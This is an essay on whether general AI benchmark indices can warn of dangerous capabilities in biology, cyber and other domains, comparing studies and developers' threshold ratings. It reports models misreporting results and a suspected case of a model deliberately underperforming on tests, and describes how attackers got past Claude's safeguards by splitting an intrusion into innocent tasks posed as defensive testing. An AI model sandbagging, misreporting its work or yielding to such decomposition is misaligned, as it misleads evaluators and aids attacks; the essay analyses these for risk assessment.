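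Suppose an older model scores 80% on an easy test and 20% on a hard one, while a newer model takes only the hard test and scores 60% (invented figures). The older model's odds of a correct answer are 4 to 1 on the easy test and 1 to 4 on the hard one, a 16-fold difference. If the same ratio holds for the newer model, its odds of 1.5 to 1 on the hard test become 24 to 1 on the easy one, which gives an estimated score of 96%.

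Epoch AI fits all the models and benchmarks together, with 41 benchmarks as of mid-2026, according to its *Overview*. The fit uses the same curve as SecureBio's Bio Capabilities Index and gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. It ignores release dates, developers and computing power. Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the slope with WeirdML, which sets unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a collection of abstract puzzles. Both benchmarks have a difficulty of 145.4.

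| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

ARC-AGI separates models better than WeirdML when their ability is close to its difficulty, but WeirdML stays useful over a wider range of ability. Epoch AI's index uses an arbitrary scale. Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and placed every other model relative to them. According to Epoch's guide to the scores, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon when the index launched.

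The formula would produce a single score whether or not models have a single general ability, so the score alone doesn't prove that they do. Better evidence is how well the scores the formula predicts match the real ones, and Epoch reports a very good match. But Epoch also warns that a highly specialised model can get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field. Someone who watched only the index could therefore miss a model trained specifically for virology.

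### How closely benchmarks agree

Epoch AI also compared the benchmarks directly, using rank correlations. A rank correlation is 1 if two benchmarks rank the same models in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other. Epoch chose benchmarks so that every pair had at least five models in common, and sorted them by hand into maths, coding, reasoning and other. The median correlation was 0.79 for pairs from the same category and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. One passage on Epoch's page swaps these values, probably by mistake, since the main text describes agreement across categories as nearly as high as agreement within them.

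On these figures, a coding test predicts how models will rank in maths almost as well as another maths test does. This is decent evidence of a common factor in the skills that developers advertise. But the four categories don't include biology, persuasion or autonomy, so extending the finding to dangerous skills is still an inference.

Five shared models is also a low minimum. If two benchmarks rank five models in the same order except that the first and third are swapped, their correlation falls from 1 to 0.6. The medians are steadier than the correlation for any single pair, but they come from the same patchy data.

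Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, avoided most of the gaps by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks themselves. Their results on capability benchmarks were similar to Epoch's. Model rankings often agreed as closely between benchmarks of different concepts, such as knowledge and reasoning, as between two benchmarks of the same concept.

By contrast, two benchmarks of the same safety concept, such as bias or refusal of harmful requests, often agreed only weakly. Desai and colleagues suggest that benchmark designers may mean different things by the same word, so the weak agreement may come from the tests as much as from the models. Still, even if a general index is a good measure of what models can do, it is probably a poor guide to how they behave. This matters most for autonomy, where a large part of the worry is that models will act without permission.

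They also found that benchmarks with a similar design sometimes agreed more closely than benchmarks meant to measure the same concept. Two multiple-choice tests can rank models alike partly because both reward skill at multiple choice. ABC-Bench (the set of biology tasks for agents) and cyber tests could also rank models alike, since both reward good coding.

### General ability and "Claudiness"

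Correlations compare benchmarks two at a time, but principal component analysis can summarize all of them together. The first component is the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models. The second is the weighted sum that accounts for the most of what remains, and so on. If models differed only in general ability, the first component would account for nearly all the variation except noise.

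In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component accounts for about half the variation in scores. Every benchmark that contributes much to it has a positive weight, and the weights are fairly similar, as expected of a general ability. The second component, which is only borderline significant, has positive weights for tests of working with computers over many steps and negative weights for vision and very hard maths. The five models that score highest on it are all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five that score lowest are all from OpenAI.

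The share depends heavily on which tests are included. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) reports 79% for twelve benchmarks on a single leaderboard, compared with half for Epoch's collection, which includes video and computer-use tests that differ from most text benchmarks. Many models had no score on many of the tests, so Epoch filled the gaps with estimates from models that had similar scores on other tests. This may have made the pattern look tidier than it is.

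Neither share shows why the scores move together, but Epoch offers two possible explanations. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only raise that one ability, which improves their models at everything. In a "contingent" world, there are many abilities, and developers must work on each one separately. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers pay for all the work.

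AI history offers examples of both narrow and general ability. AlphaGo played the board game Go better than any human and could do nothing else. Early language models, trained to predict the next word of ordinary web text, soon beat specialised programs on many language tasks. Epoch treats the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding and computer work and its models were not exceptional at advanced maths. Epoch regards developers' spending on specialised training data as stronger evidence, but notes that this training might also improve other skills.

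Abilities in different domains could rise together because they share an underlying cause, or because companies happen to invest in all of them. Benchmark scores would look nearly the same in either case, but the implications for a warning system are very different. If the cause is shared, a jump in cyber skill should bring a jump in biology even if nobody worked on biology. If the pattern comes from investment, biology improves only when somebody funds work on it, and the correlation could break whenever a company changes its priorities.

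Even if abilities in different domains don't automatically rise together, commercial demand would lead developers to build some dangerous skills. Drug companies want models that understand biology, and security firms want models that find weaknesses in software. There is much less demand for skills such as secretly copying a model's weights to another machine. Developers also find it easier to train skills that a computer can check, which would further improve coding and cyber abilities. So a strong correlation among the abilities that companies sell could make them seem better predictors of other abilities than they are.

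Epoch suggests testing the two explanations with an unusual benchmark that developers have not trained on. If models ranked on it as they do on other benchmarks, that would favour the deep-world explanation. But outsiders don't know what a model was trained on, so they can't tell which tasks are unusual for it.

### What the calendar can do on its own

Scores can also rise together simply because newer models are better at most things. An invented example has six models, two released each year, with scores on two skills.

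| Year | Model | Skill A | Skill B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | 10 | 14 |
| 1 | Second | 14 | 10 |
| 2 | First | 30 | 34 |
| 2 | Second | 34 | 30 |
| 3 | First | 50 | 54 |
| 3 | Second | 54 | 50 |

Each model's rank on A differs from its rank on B by one place. The sum of the squared differences is therefore 6, and the usual formula for six items gives

rank correlation = 1 − (6 × 6) ÷ (6 × 35) = 0.83

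That is higher than either of Epoch's medians. Within each year, however, the model that scores higher on A scores lower on B, so the correlation is −1. An evaluator who saw the record score of 54 on A and expected the same model to hold the record on B would be wrong.

A model's score on A still roughly predicts its score on B, since a model that scores around 50 on one scores around 50 on the other. But its release year would predict B just as well, without any testing. For A to add information beyond the release date, models that are better at A than expected for their date should also tend to be better than expected at B. In this example, they tend to be worse than expected at B.

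Release date strongly predicts capability in real models too. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.880 between capability and release date across 757 models, and a median correlation of 0.809 between pairs of the benchmarks used to build its capability scale. These figures aren't quite comparable, because the capability estimate combines several benchmarks and so is less noisy than any one of them. Even so, a correlation of 0.7 or 0.8 between two benchmarks is about what one would expect if both mostly tracked release date.

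Epoch AI points out this weakness in its own figures. METR's time horizons cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. Another benchmark, Fiction.liveBench, includes only models released since December 2024, so their rankings can more easily differ from one test to another.

### Taking time out of the scores

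Researchers can remove much of the effect of time by fitting a trend over time to each benchmark's scores and measuring how far each model scores above or below it. In the invented example, this would leave only the differences within each year, and the correlation would fall to −1.

It falls much less in real data. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) did this for 19 models scored on the same five benchmarks of knowledge, maths, coding and science. The mean correlation between benchmarks fell from 0.82 to 0.71, and every pair remained positively correlated. Models that did well for their time in one subject therefore tended to do well for their time in the others.

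Zhu used a larger and newer set of scores, taken from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard in July 2026. The set had 96 entries with scores on all twelve benchmarks, though a model could appear more than once under different reasoning settings. Zhu used factor analysis, which resembles principal component analysis but counts only variation that the benchmarks share, so the two studies' percentages measure slightly different things.

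| Data | Entries | Share of the first dimension | Share after removing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 19 | 90% | 77% |
| Zhu, every setting | 96 | 74.5% | 59.6% |
| Zhu, one entry per model | 89 | 90.2% | 66.1% |

In all three rows, the first dimension shrinks but remains the largest by far. However, Zhu's estimate is imprecise. The 95% interval for the 96 entries runs from a fall of 32.7 percentage points to a rise of 5.3, so time might explain almost none of the general factor or nearly half of it.

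Zhu had also decided beforehand that a drop of at least 15 points would count as support for the idea that the factor is partly a time trend. The drop was 14.9 points, and Zhu reported the test as failed. Tufte asked people who claim to have found bellwethers to make this kind of advance commitment, which is rare in work on AI.

Adjusting for time may remove too much, because later models also have better data, better training methods and more computing power, which are real common causes of progress. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found something similar with model size. On a leaderboard of open models, the dominant factor in the scores appeared to be mostly a proxy for the number of parameters. According to Zhu's summary of that work, adjusting for size lowered the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48.

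If larger models are better at everything, abilities rise together. Model size then gives the developer an earlier indicator than any benchmark, because the developer knows how large a model will be before training starts. Outsiders usually don't know, since most developers no longer publish the figure, so a general index is a useful substitute for them.

### Smaller patterns under the general one

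Krakauer's results also suggest that the general factor may have weakened. Among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, the first component accounted for 92% of the variation in scores on four benchmarks. It accounted for 80% among seven models from the next six months, and 64% among later models, released when developers had begun to build reasoning models.

This would be an important change, because a general index would become a worse guide just as models became more dangerous. But the last figure is based on only four models. With four models and four benchmarks, the first component must account for at least a third of the variation even if the scores are pure noise, and usually much more. Krakauer says this group is too small to confirm a second factor.

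There is better evidence that some abilities are more closely related than others. With the effect of time removed, the strongest correlation among Krakauer's five benchmarks was 0.90, between school arithmetic problems and short programming tasks. Competition maths and graduate-level science questions had a correlation of 0.86. The weakest correlation was 0.47, between the arithmetic problems and the science questions.

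Krakauer also subtracts the general factor and finds that most of the remaining correlations are negative, with an average of −0.24. Most of this effect comes from the subtraction itself, so it is weak evidence of trade-offs between skills. Subtracting an average from five scores makes some of the remainders positive and others negative, which alone produces a typical correlation of about −0.25. The grouping is more believable because it also appears when only the time trend is removed.

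Zhu checked for smaller patterns by hiding one benchmark and predicting its scores from the other eleven. For the four benchmarks of paid professional work and tool use, a single average of the other scores explained 77% of the variation between models, and three factors explained 81%. This small gain was unlikely to be due to chance with the simple linear methods that predicted best, but three factors did worse than the average with methods based on decision trees. Zhu also tested whether a second factor was larger than random data would produce, and found only one factor.

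So two reasonable tests gave different answers on the same data. Earlier studies also disagree. Zhu notes that Ilić and Gignac (2024) found a general factor across 591 models, Burnell and colleagues (2023) found three factors in 29 models, and Maimon and colleagues (2026) found eight in 60. Part of the difference comes from each team's rule for when a factor is large enough to count.

The ADeLe Team, which promotes a rival way of testing models, thinks such disagreements show that factor analysis is the wrong tool. People's mental abilities have a fairly stable structure, whereas the population of AI models changes every few months. Factor analysis also misses any ability that all the models in a generation have, or that all of them lack, because it relies on differences between models.

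That second point matters a lot for dangerous capabilities because thresholds often concern things that no model can do yet. GPT-5.6 Sol failed AISI's Zero Energy range every time. If all earlier models would have failed it too, scores on the range could not correlate with anything until GPT-6 Astra arrived, so no study of older scores could have shown whether the ability to complete the range was part of the general factor.

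The team defined 18 abilities in advance, including attention, reasoning and several kinds of knowledge, rather than looking for factors in the scores. It rated how much of each ability a question required and estimated the level at which each model began to fail. It then used these profiles to predict whether 15 models would correctly answer questions from unfamiliar tasks. Given one question that a model got right and one that it got wrong, the method gave the first a higher chance of success 73% to 85% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing.

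This shows that detailed profiles have some predictive value for tasks they were not built on, but not that they can predict a dangerous capability. Developers have also released much more powerful models since the team first published the method in March 2025. The team overreaches in claiming that uneven skills are inconsistent with models having only one to three underlying abilities. In Epoch's analysis, the general component explains only about half the variation, which leaves plenty of room for uneven skills.

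### Cyber and biology on the same chart

Most of this evidence concerns maths, coding and general knowledge. Comparing actual risk domains is harder because evaluators seldom design their tests to be used together. *FUSE* (2026) says the closest existing work is specific to one vendor, covers only one capability, or reports separate measurements that cannot be combined into one profile.

SecureBio has made one of the few direct comparisons, plotting models' cyber scores against their biology scores. It concludes from the relationship that "the same story will unfold in biology", meaning that it expects a model to do for biology what Claude Mythos Preview did for cyber. The accompanying article gives no number for the correlation.

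The chart is relevant evidence, but the six invented models show why it is weak evidence on its own. Cyber and biology scores have both risen for several years, so plotting one against the other would produce a rising pattern even if cyber skill didn't predict biology skill among models released at the same time. Some newer models also lose biology points by refusing to answer, which makes the comparison harder. Similar growth rates, such as those METR has compared across domains, would not show that the abilities are linked either, because two independent abilities can grow equally fast.

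A more convincing test would compare models released within a few months of one another, measuring how far each was ahead of or behind the trend in both domains. SecureBio could probably do this for biology because it runs all its tests with the same settings.

In June 2026 Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into an index and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. The benchmarks mostly measure how well models exploit weaknesses, so the index is a poorer measure of how well models find them.

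These estimates weaken the earlier evidence that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on cyber benchmarks, which had suggested that both companies benefited from the same general progress. Epoch explains that some of the comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, and others used benchmarks on which both models scored near the maximum. The version Anthropic gave its partners in April was clearly better at developing exploits.

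Mythos Preview also offers a rough test of the general index. Todd reported outside estimates that put the model on trend on Epoch's main index. If both estimates are right, the model was several months ahead in cyber and about on schedule elsewhere, and someone watching only the general index would have missed the jump. Epoch's main index contains almost no cyber benchmarks, so a jump in cyber is less likely to show up there. However, Anthropic's own index showed unusually fast progress with this model, so the gain may have been broader than Epoch's benchmarks could measure.

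Epoch AI now publishes separate indices for maths, software engineering and cyber, but their long-run trends are not evidence that the domains progress together. *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the method scales each index to rise at the same overall pace as the general one. Even if cyber skill had grown twice as fast as general ability for years, the two indices would still rise at the same overall pace. The indices can reveal a sudden jump, or one company's models moving from below average to above average in a domain, which are more useful for a warning system than long-run trends.

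### What each approach needs to work

A single index is enough only if models that score high on it for their release date also tend to do so in each dangerous domain, and the exceptions are small. Krakauer's and Zhu's results give some reason to expect the first condition to hold for ordinary benchmarks. The second is more doubtful, because when Zhu predicted a hidden benchmark from the average of the others, the typical error was 0.47 standard deviations. If a danger threshold lies half a standard deviation above a model's predicted score and the errors follow a bell curve, the model has about a one in seven chance of being over the threshold. Errors for biology could well be larger, since Zhu's benchmarks had more in common with one another than any of them has with a virology test.

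The common factor must also persist when companies change how they train their models. It would persist if it reflects something fundamental about how models gain abilities. But if it exists only because developers are spending on every ability at once, a company that put most of its effort into cyber or biology could break the pattern with a single model.

Measuring each domain separately avoids these assumptions but creates more opportunities for error. Suppose evaluators watch five domains, with one indicator for each, and every indicator has a 10% chance of a false alarm in a year without danger (an invented rate). If the indicators are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in such a year is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%.

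If one common factor made all five indicators always go off together, the chance of at least one false alarm would stay at 10%. False alarms therefore increase most when the domains are independent, which is also when evaluators most need separate tests.

Evaluators could make each indicator stricter, but they would then miss more real dangers. Each indicator would need a false-alarm rate of about 2% to bring the combined rate back down to 10%. Evaluators could also wait until two of the five indicators went off, which would happen by chance in only about 8% of years. But they would then miss a danger confined to one domain, which separate measurement is supposed to catch.

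Checking each alarm with a second test is more promising. If the second test also had a 10% chance of being wrong, independently of the first, the chance of at least one confirmed false alarm in a year would fall to about 5%. Cyber evaluators could often run a second test within days by moving from narrow tasks to a full cyber range. In biology, the natural second test is a laboratory trial like Active Site's, which took more than a year.

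## Which domain has moved first so far

If one domain reliably moved before the others, evaluators would have good reason to test it most often. So far, biology and cyber each have a claim to have moved first. Biology led on written tests and in formal warnings from Anthropic and OpenAI, but the first serious attack carried out mostly by a model was a cyberattack.

| Domain | First matched experts on a test | First declared threshold | First documented harm or real-world use |
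|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Early 2024, on open-ended questions | May 2025, as a precaution (Anthropic) | No publicly known attack |
| Cyber | 2025, on some expert-level tasks | February 2026, as a precaution (OpenAI) | November 2025, when Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign |
| Automated AI research | Between May 2025 and April 2026, on speeding up one training program | November 2026 (Anthropic and OpenAI) | From about October 2025, faster progress at Anthropic |
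| Autonomy | No comparable expert score | None from OpenAI, which stopped tracking it in April 2025 | July 2026, the Hugging Face breach |
| Persuasion | 2026, against debaters and canvassers | None from OpenAI, which stopped tracking it in April 2025 | May 2024, when OpenAI disclosed influence operations |

The last column mixes very different events. Faster research at Anthropic is a real-world effect but not a harm. The influence operations have the earliest date, but OpenAI found no sign that its models had helped them reach a much larger audience. Persuasion moved first if any misuse counts, but cyber did if only serious harm counts.

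### Answering questions and doing the work

AISI provides the fairest comparison of test dates because it ran the tests in both domains. At the beginning of 2024, models outscored biology PhDs for the first time on its set of more than 280 open-ended questions. The PhDs averaged 38%, and by 2025 the best models scored about 60% higher than that, or roughly 61%.

Cyber looked far behind in early 2024, when models completed just over 10% of AISI's apprentice-level tasks, which call for less than a year of experience. In 2025, AISI first saw a model complete expert-level tasks, which typically call for more than ten years of experience.

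Biology's apparent lead of about a year comes from comparing two very different bars. To match the biologists, a model had to beat the average PhD on questions that PhDs mostly got wrong, while matching the cyber experts meant finishing a task that would normally require someone with a decade of practice. AISI could have picked an easier cyber bar, such as completing half the apprentice-level tasks, but models didn't reach that one until 2025 either.

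The kind of test probably matters more than how high its threshold is set. The biology set tested whether models could answer questions, while the cyber tasks required them to act on a computer, and language models learned to answer questions much earlier than they learned to carry out long tasks. When AISI tested more than question answering in biology, models succeeded later. They first wrote feasible laboratory protocols in late 2024. In 2025 they could find the DNA sequences needed for a plasmid, a circular piece of DNA used in genetic engineering, but still struggled to design one from start to finish, making errors such as joining the pieces in the wrong order.

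Biology is clearly ahead in knowledge but not obviously ahead in multi-step work. Some of the apparent ranking of domains reflects differences in the kinds of test used.

### Warnings issued as a precaution

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards against helping people make biological and similar weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model had crossed the capability threshold requiring these safeguards, but it could no longer rule this out. In July OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could operate a computer, "High" in biology. OpenAI also called its rating a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

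OpenAI didn't rate a model High in cyber until February 2026, about seven months later, and that rating was also a precaution. Cyber then overtook biology. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed "preliminary evidence" that the unreleased Astra model might meet the Critical threshold for cyber, the highest level in the company's framework. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in September. It has not rated any released model Critical in biology.

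Google's order was different, with cyber first. Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds below its main capability thresholds, to flag a model whose successors might cross a main threshold within months. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyber in mid-2025, and a later version, Deep Think, reached the one for biological and similar weapons that August. So the domain that came first was not the same for all three developers, though their models were broadly similar.

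The biological ratings seem to be precautions rather than findings about what models could do. That same summer, Active Site's laboratory trial detected no large benefit to novices. That doesn't mean the ratings were mistakes, since precautions are for cases where the evidence is incomplete. But when a developer takes a precaution depends on how much doubt it will tolerate as well as on the model.

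Suppose evaluators' estimate of the chance that a model has crossed a dangerous-capability threshold starts at zero in both biology and cyber and rises by 10 percentage points every three months (these figures are invented). A developer that acts at 10% in biology but 50% in cyber will declare the biology threshold crossed a year before the cyber threshold, even though the evidence was equally strong in both domains throughout.

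A developer could have good reasons for acting sooner in biology, where the possible damage is greater and doubts take longer to settle.

Anthropic's wording has since become firmer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, concludes that the model has reached "CB-1", the level at which people with only basic technical training would get real help from it in making a known chemical or biological weapon. With some uncertainty, it places the model below "CB-2", the level at which a model could substitute for the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. If we count only positive findings, and not refusals to rule a capability out, biology moved later than May 2025.

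### Levels with the same name

OpenAI's "High" label stands for different levels of difficulty and harm in the three domains where it is used. In the 2025 version of its framework, a model is High in biology if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. In cyber, it has to remove bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets. In AI self-improvement, it has to help OpenAI's researchers about as much as if each had a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant.

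These levels share no common unit. If OpenAI had required a model to help experts instead of novices, models would have reached the biological level later, even if their capabilities were the same. Setting a higher or lower level for self-improvement would also have changed when models reached it.

In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both rated new models in all three domains, about a week apart. The commentator thezvi reviewed both sets of ratings.

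| Domain | Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.2 | OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | Second threshold (CB-2) not met | High |
| Cyber | Second tier not met | Critical |
| Automated AI research | Threshold not met by this model, but met by the company a day later | High |

At OpenAI, cyber reached the top level two months before any released model reached High in self-improvement. Anthropic met its threshold for automated research while its newest model was still below the second cyber tier. Yet the two companies' models were about equally capable overall on Epoch AI's index, as thezvi points out in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

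Much of the disagreement probably comes from the definitions, though the models may also differ in specific skills. Anthropic's second cyber tier requires a model to conduct operations completely autonomously, develop new attack methods and adapt to stay inside a network. That is a demanding standard, but OpenAI's Critical level is meant to be demanding too.

OpenAI had strong evidence of GPT-6.2 Astra's cyber skill. In a test using flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine that became public between June and August, it ran code of its own choosing in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. But a Critical rating doesn't mean that a model can break into anything. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), no model broke into a fully protected target in Irregular's tests, and the 15 hardest challenges remained unsolved.

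Google also published an assessment that autumn, the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). According to thezvi's summary in *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google could not rule out that the model had crossed various thresholds.

### Judgement calls in both directions

thezvi accepts Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2, but wants to know what result would have changed it. The evidence shows why that matters. In one exercise, participants worked with the model for up to 16 hours on a scenario about bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Afterwards 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished in that time without it. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5.

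None of the reports scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was good at finding literature and running analyses, but bad at judging which ideas were new or which technical details mattered. A developer could see a large change in this exercise if it cared mainly about time saved, but very little if it cared mainly about whether the plan would work. Unless the developer chooses the measure and the passing score beforehand, the date it gives for crossing the threshold will depend partly on its preferences.

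Anthropic's threshold for automated research was a doubled pace, and its estimate for Mythos 5.2 was 1.88 times the earlier pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.62 to 2.28. When Anthropic refitted the estimate 100 times, 32 of the results were 2 or higher. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi argues that with these figures the company could not confidently place the model below the threshold.

Those 32 refits don't amount to a 32% probability, because they capture only some of the uncertainty. They do show that Anthropic applied a different standard here than it did for biology in May 2025, when being unable to rule out a dangerous capability was enough to trigger the safeguards. Under that earlier standard, Mythos 5.2 would have counted as over the threshold for automated research.

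The next day, Anthropic concluded that it had met the threshold, and METR's independent figures gave that conclusion some support. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR found Anthropic seemed to have made as much benchmark progress in the past year as in the two years from October 2023 to October 2025. This was unexpected given the September system card, where Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5.1 was speeding up research in line with current trends and remained well below its human researchers.

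### An espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected attackers using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into organisations' systems. It disclosed the campaign that November and attributed it to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and got into a few of them.

The attackers chose the targets and built a framework around Claude. Claude looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, with humans stepping in at a handful of decision points. The attackers got past Claude's training by breaking the operation into small, innocent-looking tasks and telling Claude that it worked for a security firm running defensive tests.

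Claude also sometimes claimed to have found passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as a secret discovery, so people had to check its results. Most of the public account comes from Anthropic, which had the best view of what its model did but could see less of the damage inside the victims' networks.

The campaign did not need a model with a long time horizon. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that same month, had an 80% time horizon of only 16 minutes on AISI's cyber tasks. The attackers cut the operation into short pieces, so the model did not have to run all of it reliably, and they could repeat any piece that failed. A test of what a model can do alone would have understated what this group could do with it.

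The attack also became public about three months before OpenAI first rated one of its models High in cyber, which shows that serious harm can come before a developer declares the matching threshold. It doesn't show that OpenAI rated its own model too late, because the attackers used another company's model. In biology, by contrast, more than a year and a half has passed since the first declaration without a publicly known attack.

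Part of the reason is that people attempt cyberattacks far more often than biological ones. Suppose attackers carry out 1,000 serious cyber operations a year, and AI makes the difference between failure and success in 1% of them (invented figures). The first such case would appear after about five weeks on average. If people attempt a serious biological attack once every five years and AI is decisive in the same 1% of attempts, the average wait is 500 years. Even if AI helps equally in two domains, the first documented harm can therefore appear years earlier in the one with many more attempts.

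Companies also detect some kinds of misuse more easily than others. Anthropic could reconstruct the espionage campaign because the attackers sent their requests through its service. It would have seen nothing if they had run an openly available model on their own computers. Someone who asks a chatbot for advice and then works in a private laboratory might leave no evidence except the conversation.

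### Predictions about what comes next

Explaining afterwards why the domains moved in a particular order is much easier than predicting that order. SecureBio expects biology to follow cyber and have its own "Mythos moment", but it gives no date, so the absence of such a moment so far can't refute the prediction.

The first evidence since then is mixed. SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November, including a variant with no biological safeguards, so refusals are a less likely explanation for weak scores. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that some scores rose and others fell compared with earlier models, with no distinct step up in biological capability. The same model had improved substantially on OpenAI's browser exploit tests.

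Other evaluators disagree about how far its biology skills have come. OpenAI's tests for High capability showed a slight decline, and its tests for Critical capability showed a small improvement. Sequitur Research, an outside evaluator, found large improvements. thezvi suspects that the model recognised some of the tests and deliberately underperformed, which would reconcile the results but is hard to confirm. If models do this, evaluators could record a jump in biology months late, and the order of the domains would be wrong even with a well-chosen test.

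OpenAI has started to prepare for a model that crosses its Critical threshold in biology and is working through four scenarios in detail. This shows that the company thinks such a model is worth preparing for, but neither OpenAI nor SecureBio has committed to a date.

Anthropic made a more precise prediction about automated research. It warned in an amended share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" its threshold, and confirmed in the next amendment that it had, as Zinner recounts. This is a weak test of foresight, because Anthropic was predicting its own decision using internal data. It also concedes in the same prospectus that it has in the past identified a significant acceleration only after it had happened.

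AISI's failed forecast for its Zero Energy range was a better test because AISI specified an event and a deadline in advance. Forecasting which of several domains will reach a threshold first is even harder, because an error about any one of them can change the order.

### How little one history can prove

A single case of biology crossing a threshold before cyber is some evidence that it always does. For someone who starts out thinking this is as likely as the order being a coin toss, it raises the probability from 50% to 67%. It would take five such results in a row to reach 97%.

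The five dates in the table depend partly on each other. Developers look at test scores when they set their ratings, so biology's early lead on tests helps explain its early lead in ratings. Anthropic and OpenAI also read each other's work and worry about many of the same scenarios, so the fact that both declared biology first within about two months of each other is closer to one observation than two.

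Having three yardsticks to choose from also makes it easier to find support for a favourite domain. If each of the five domains were equally likely to come first on any yardstick, and the yardsticks were independent, a given domain would have a 49% chance of coming first on at least one of them.

Predicting the complete order would be far more impressive, because five domains can finish in 120 orders and a random guess would be right less than 1% of the time. Anthropic's CB-2 and its second cyber tier would be a good pair for a smaller version of this exercise, because the company considered neither met as of November 2026.

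## How much warning one domain gives, and when the signal fails

Knowing which domain moves first is of little use without knowing how far the others lag behind it. Nobody has measured that lag for the five risk domains. The nearest substitute is METR's comparison of ordinary skills, which found that models' ability to operate a computer through its screen was about two years behind their ability to write software. Later benchmark results show how well that gap worked as a forecast.

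### Software and screens in 2025

METR had found that models' time horizons on software tasks were growing exponentially. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, which METR published in July 2025, examined whether other kinds of work followed the same pattern. It mostly reused public scores on nine benchmarks for which METR could estimate how long the tasks take people.

| Kind of work | 50% time horizon | Doubling time |
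|---|---|---|
| Software, contest maths, science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer or browser | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving | Measured by a different method | About 20 months |
| Questions about videos | No meaningful horizon | None |

None of these is a risk domain. METR listed tests of dangerous capabilities, including one on laboratory protocols, only as possible future work.

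The horizons come from a curve that relates a model's success to how long a task takes a person. Leaving aside lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions, it is

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h ÷ t)))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the model's horizon (the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success), and β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. On METR's software tasks β averaged about 0.6, so doubling a task's length divides the odds of success by about 1.8.

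The curve is useful only if longer tasks are harder for models. Longer videos were not much harder for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which correctly answered 81.7% of questions about clips under two minutes and 67.4% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. A horizon in hours might also mean very little in laboratory biology, where a culture may take two weeks to grow without being difficult to grow.

For computer use, METR had only overall scores, so it couldn't estimate β and assumed 0.6. The estimated horizon depends heavily on that value. In an invented example, every task takes two minutes and a model completes 20% of them. Its horizon is 24 seconds if β is 0.6, but 5 seconds if β is 0.3 and 46 seconds if β is 1. If horizons double every four months, going from 5 to 46 seconds takes about 13 months. METR called its estimate for OSWorld, the main computer-use benchmark, highly uncertain.

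### From a gap to a number of months

If one skill is G times behind another and keeps doubling at a steady pace, the time it needs to reach the leader's present level is

lead time = log₂(G) × doubling time of the lagging skill

A 40-fold gap is 5.3 doublings and a 100-fold gap is 6.6.

| Doubling time of the lagging skill | Lead time, 40-fold gap | Lead time, 100-fold gap |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 16 months | 19 months |
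| 4 months | 21 months | 27 months |
| 7 months | 37 months | 47 months |
| 20 months | 106 months | 133 months |

METR's figure of "about two years" matches the four-month row. The 89-day and seven-month figures are both estimates for software, the first for models released since 2024 and the second for the whole period since 2019. Applying them to computer use assumes that it was improving at a similar rate. The last row keeps the same gap but assumes the lagging skill improves as slowly as self-driving, which lengthens the warning from about two years to about a decade.

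The calculation also assumes a constant pace. If AI begins to speed up its own development and every doubling takes half as long, a 24-month lead shrinks to 12 months, even though the lagging skill is the same number of doublings behind.

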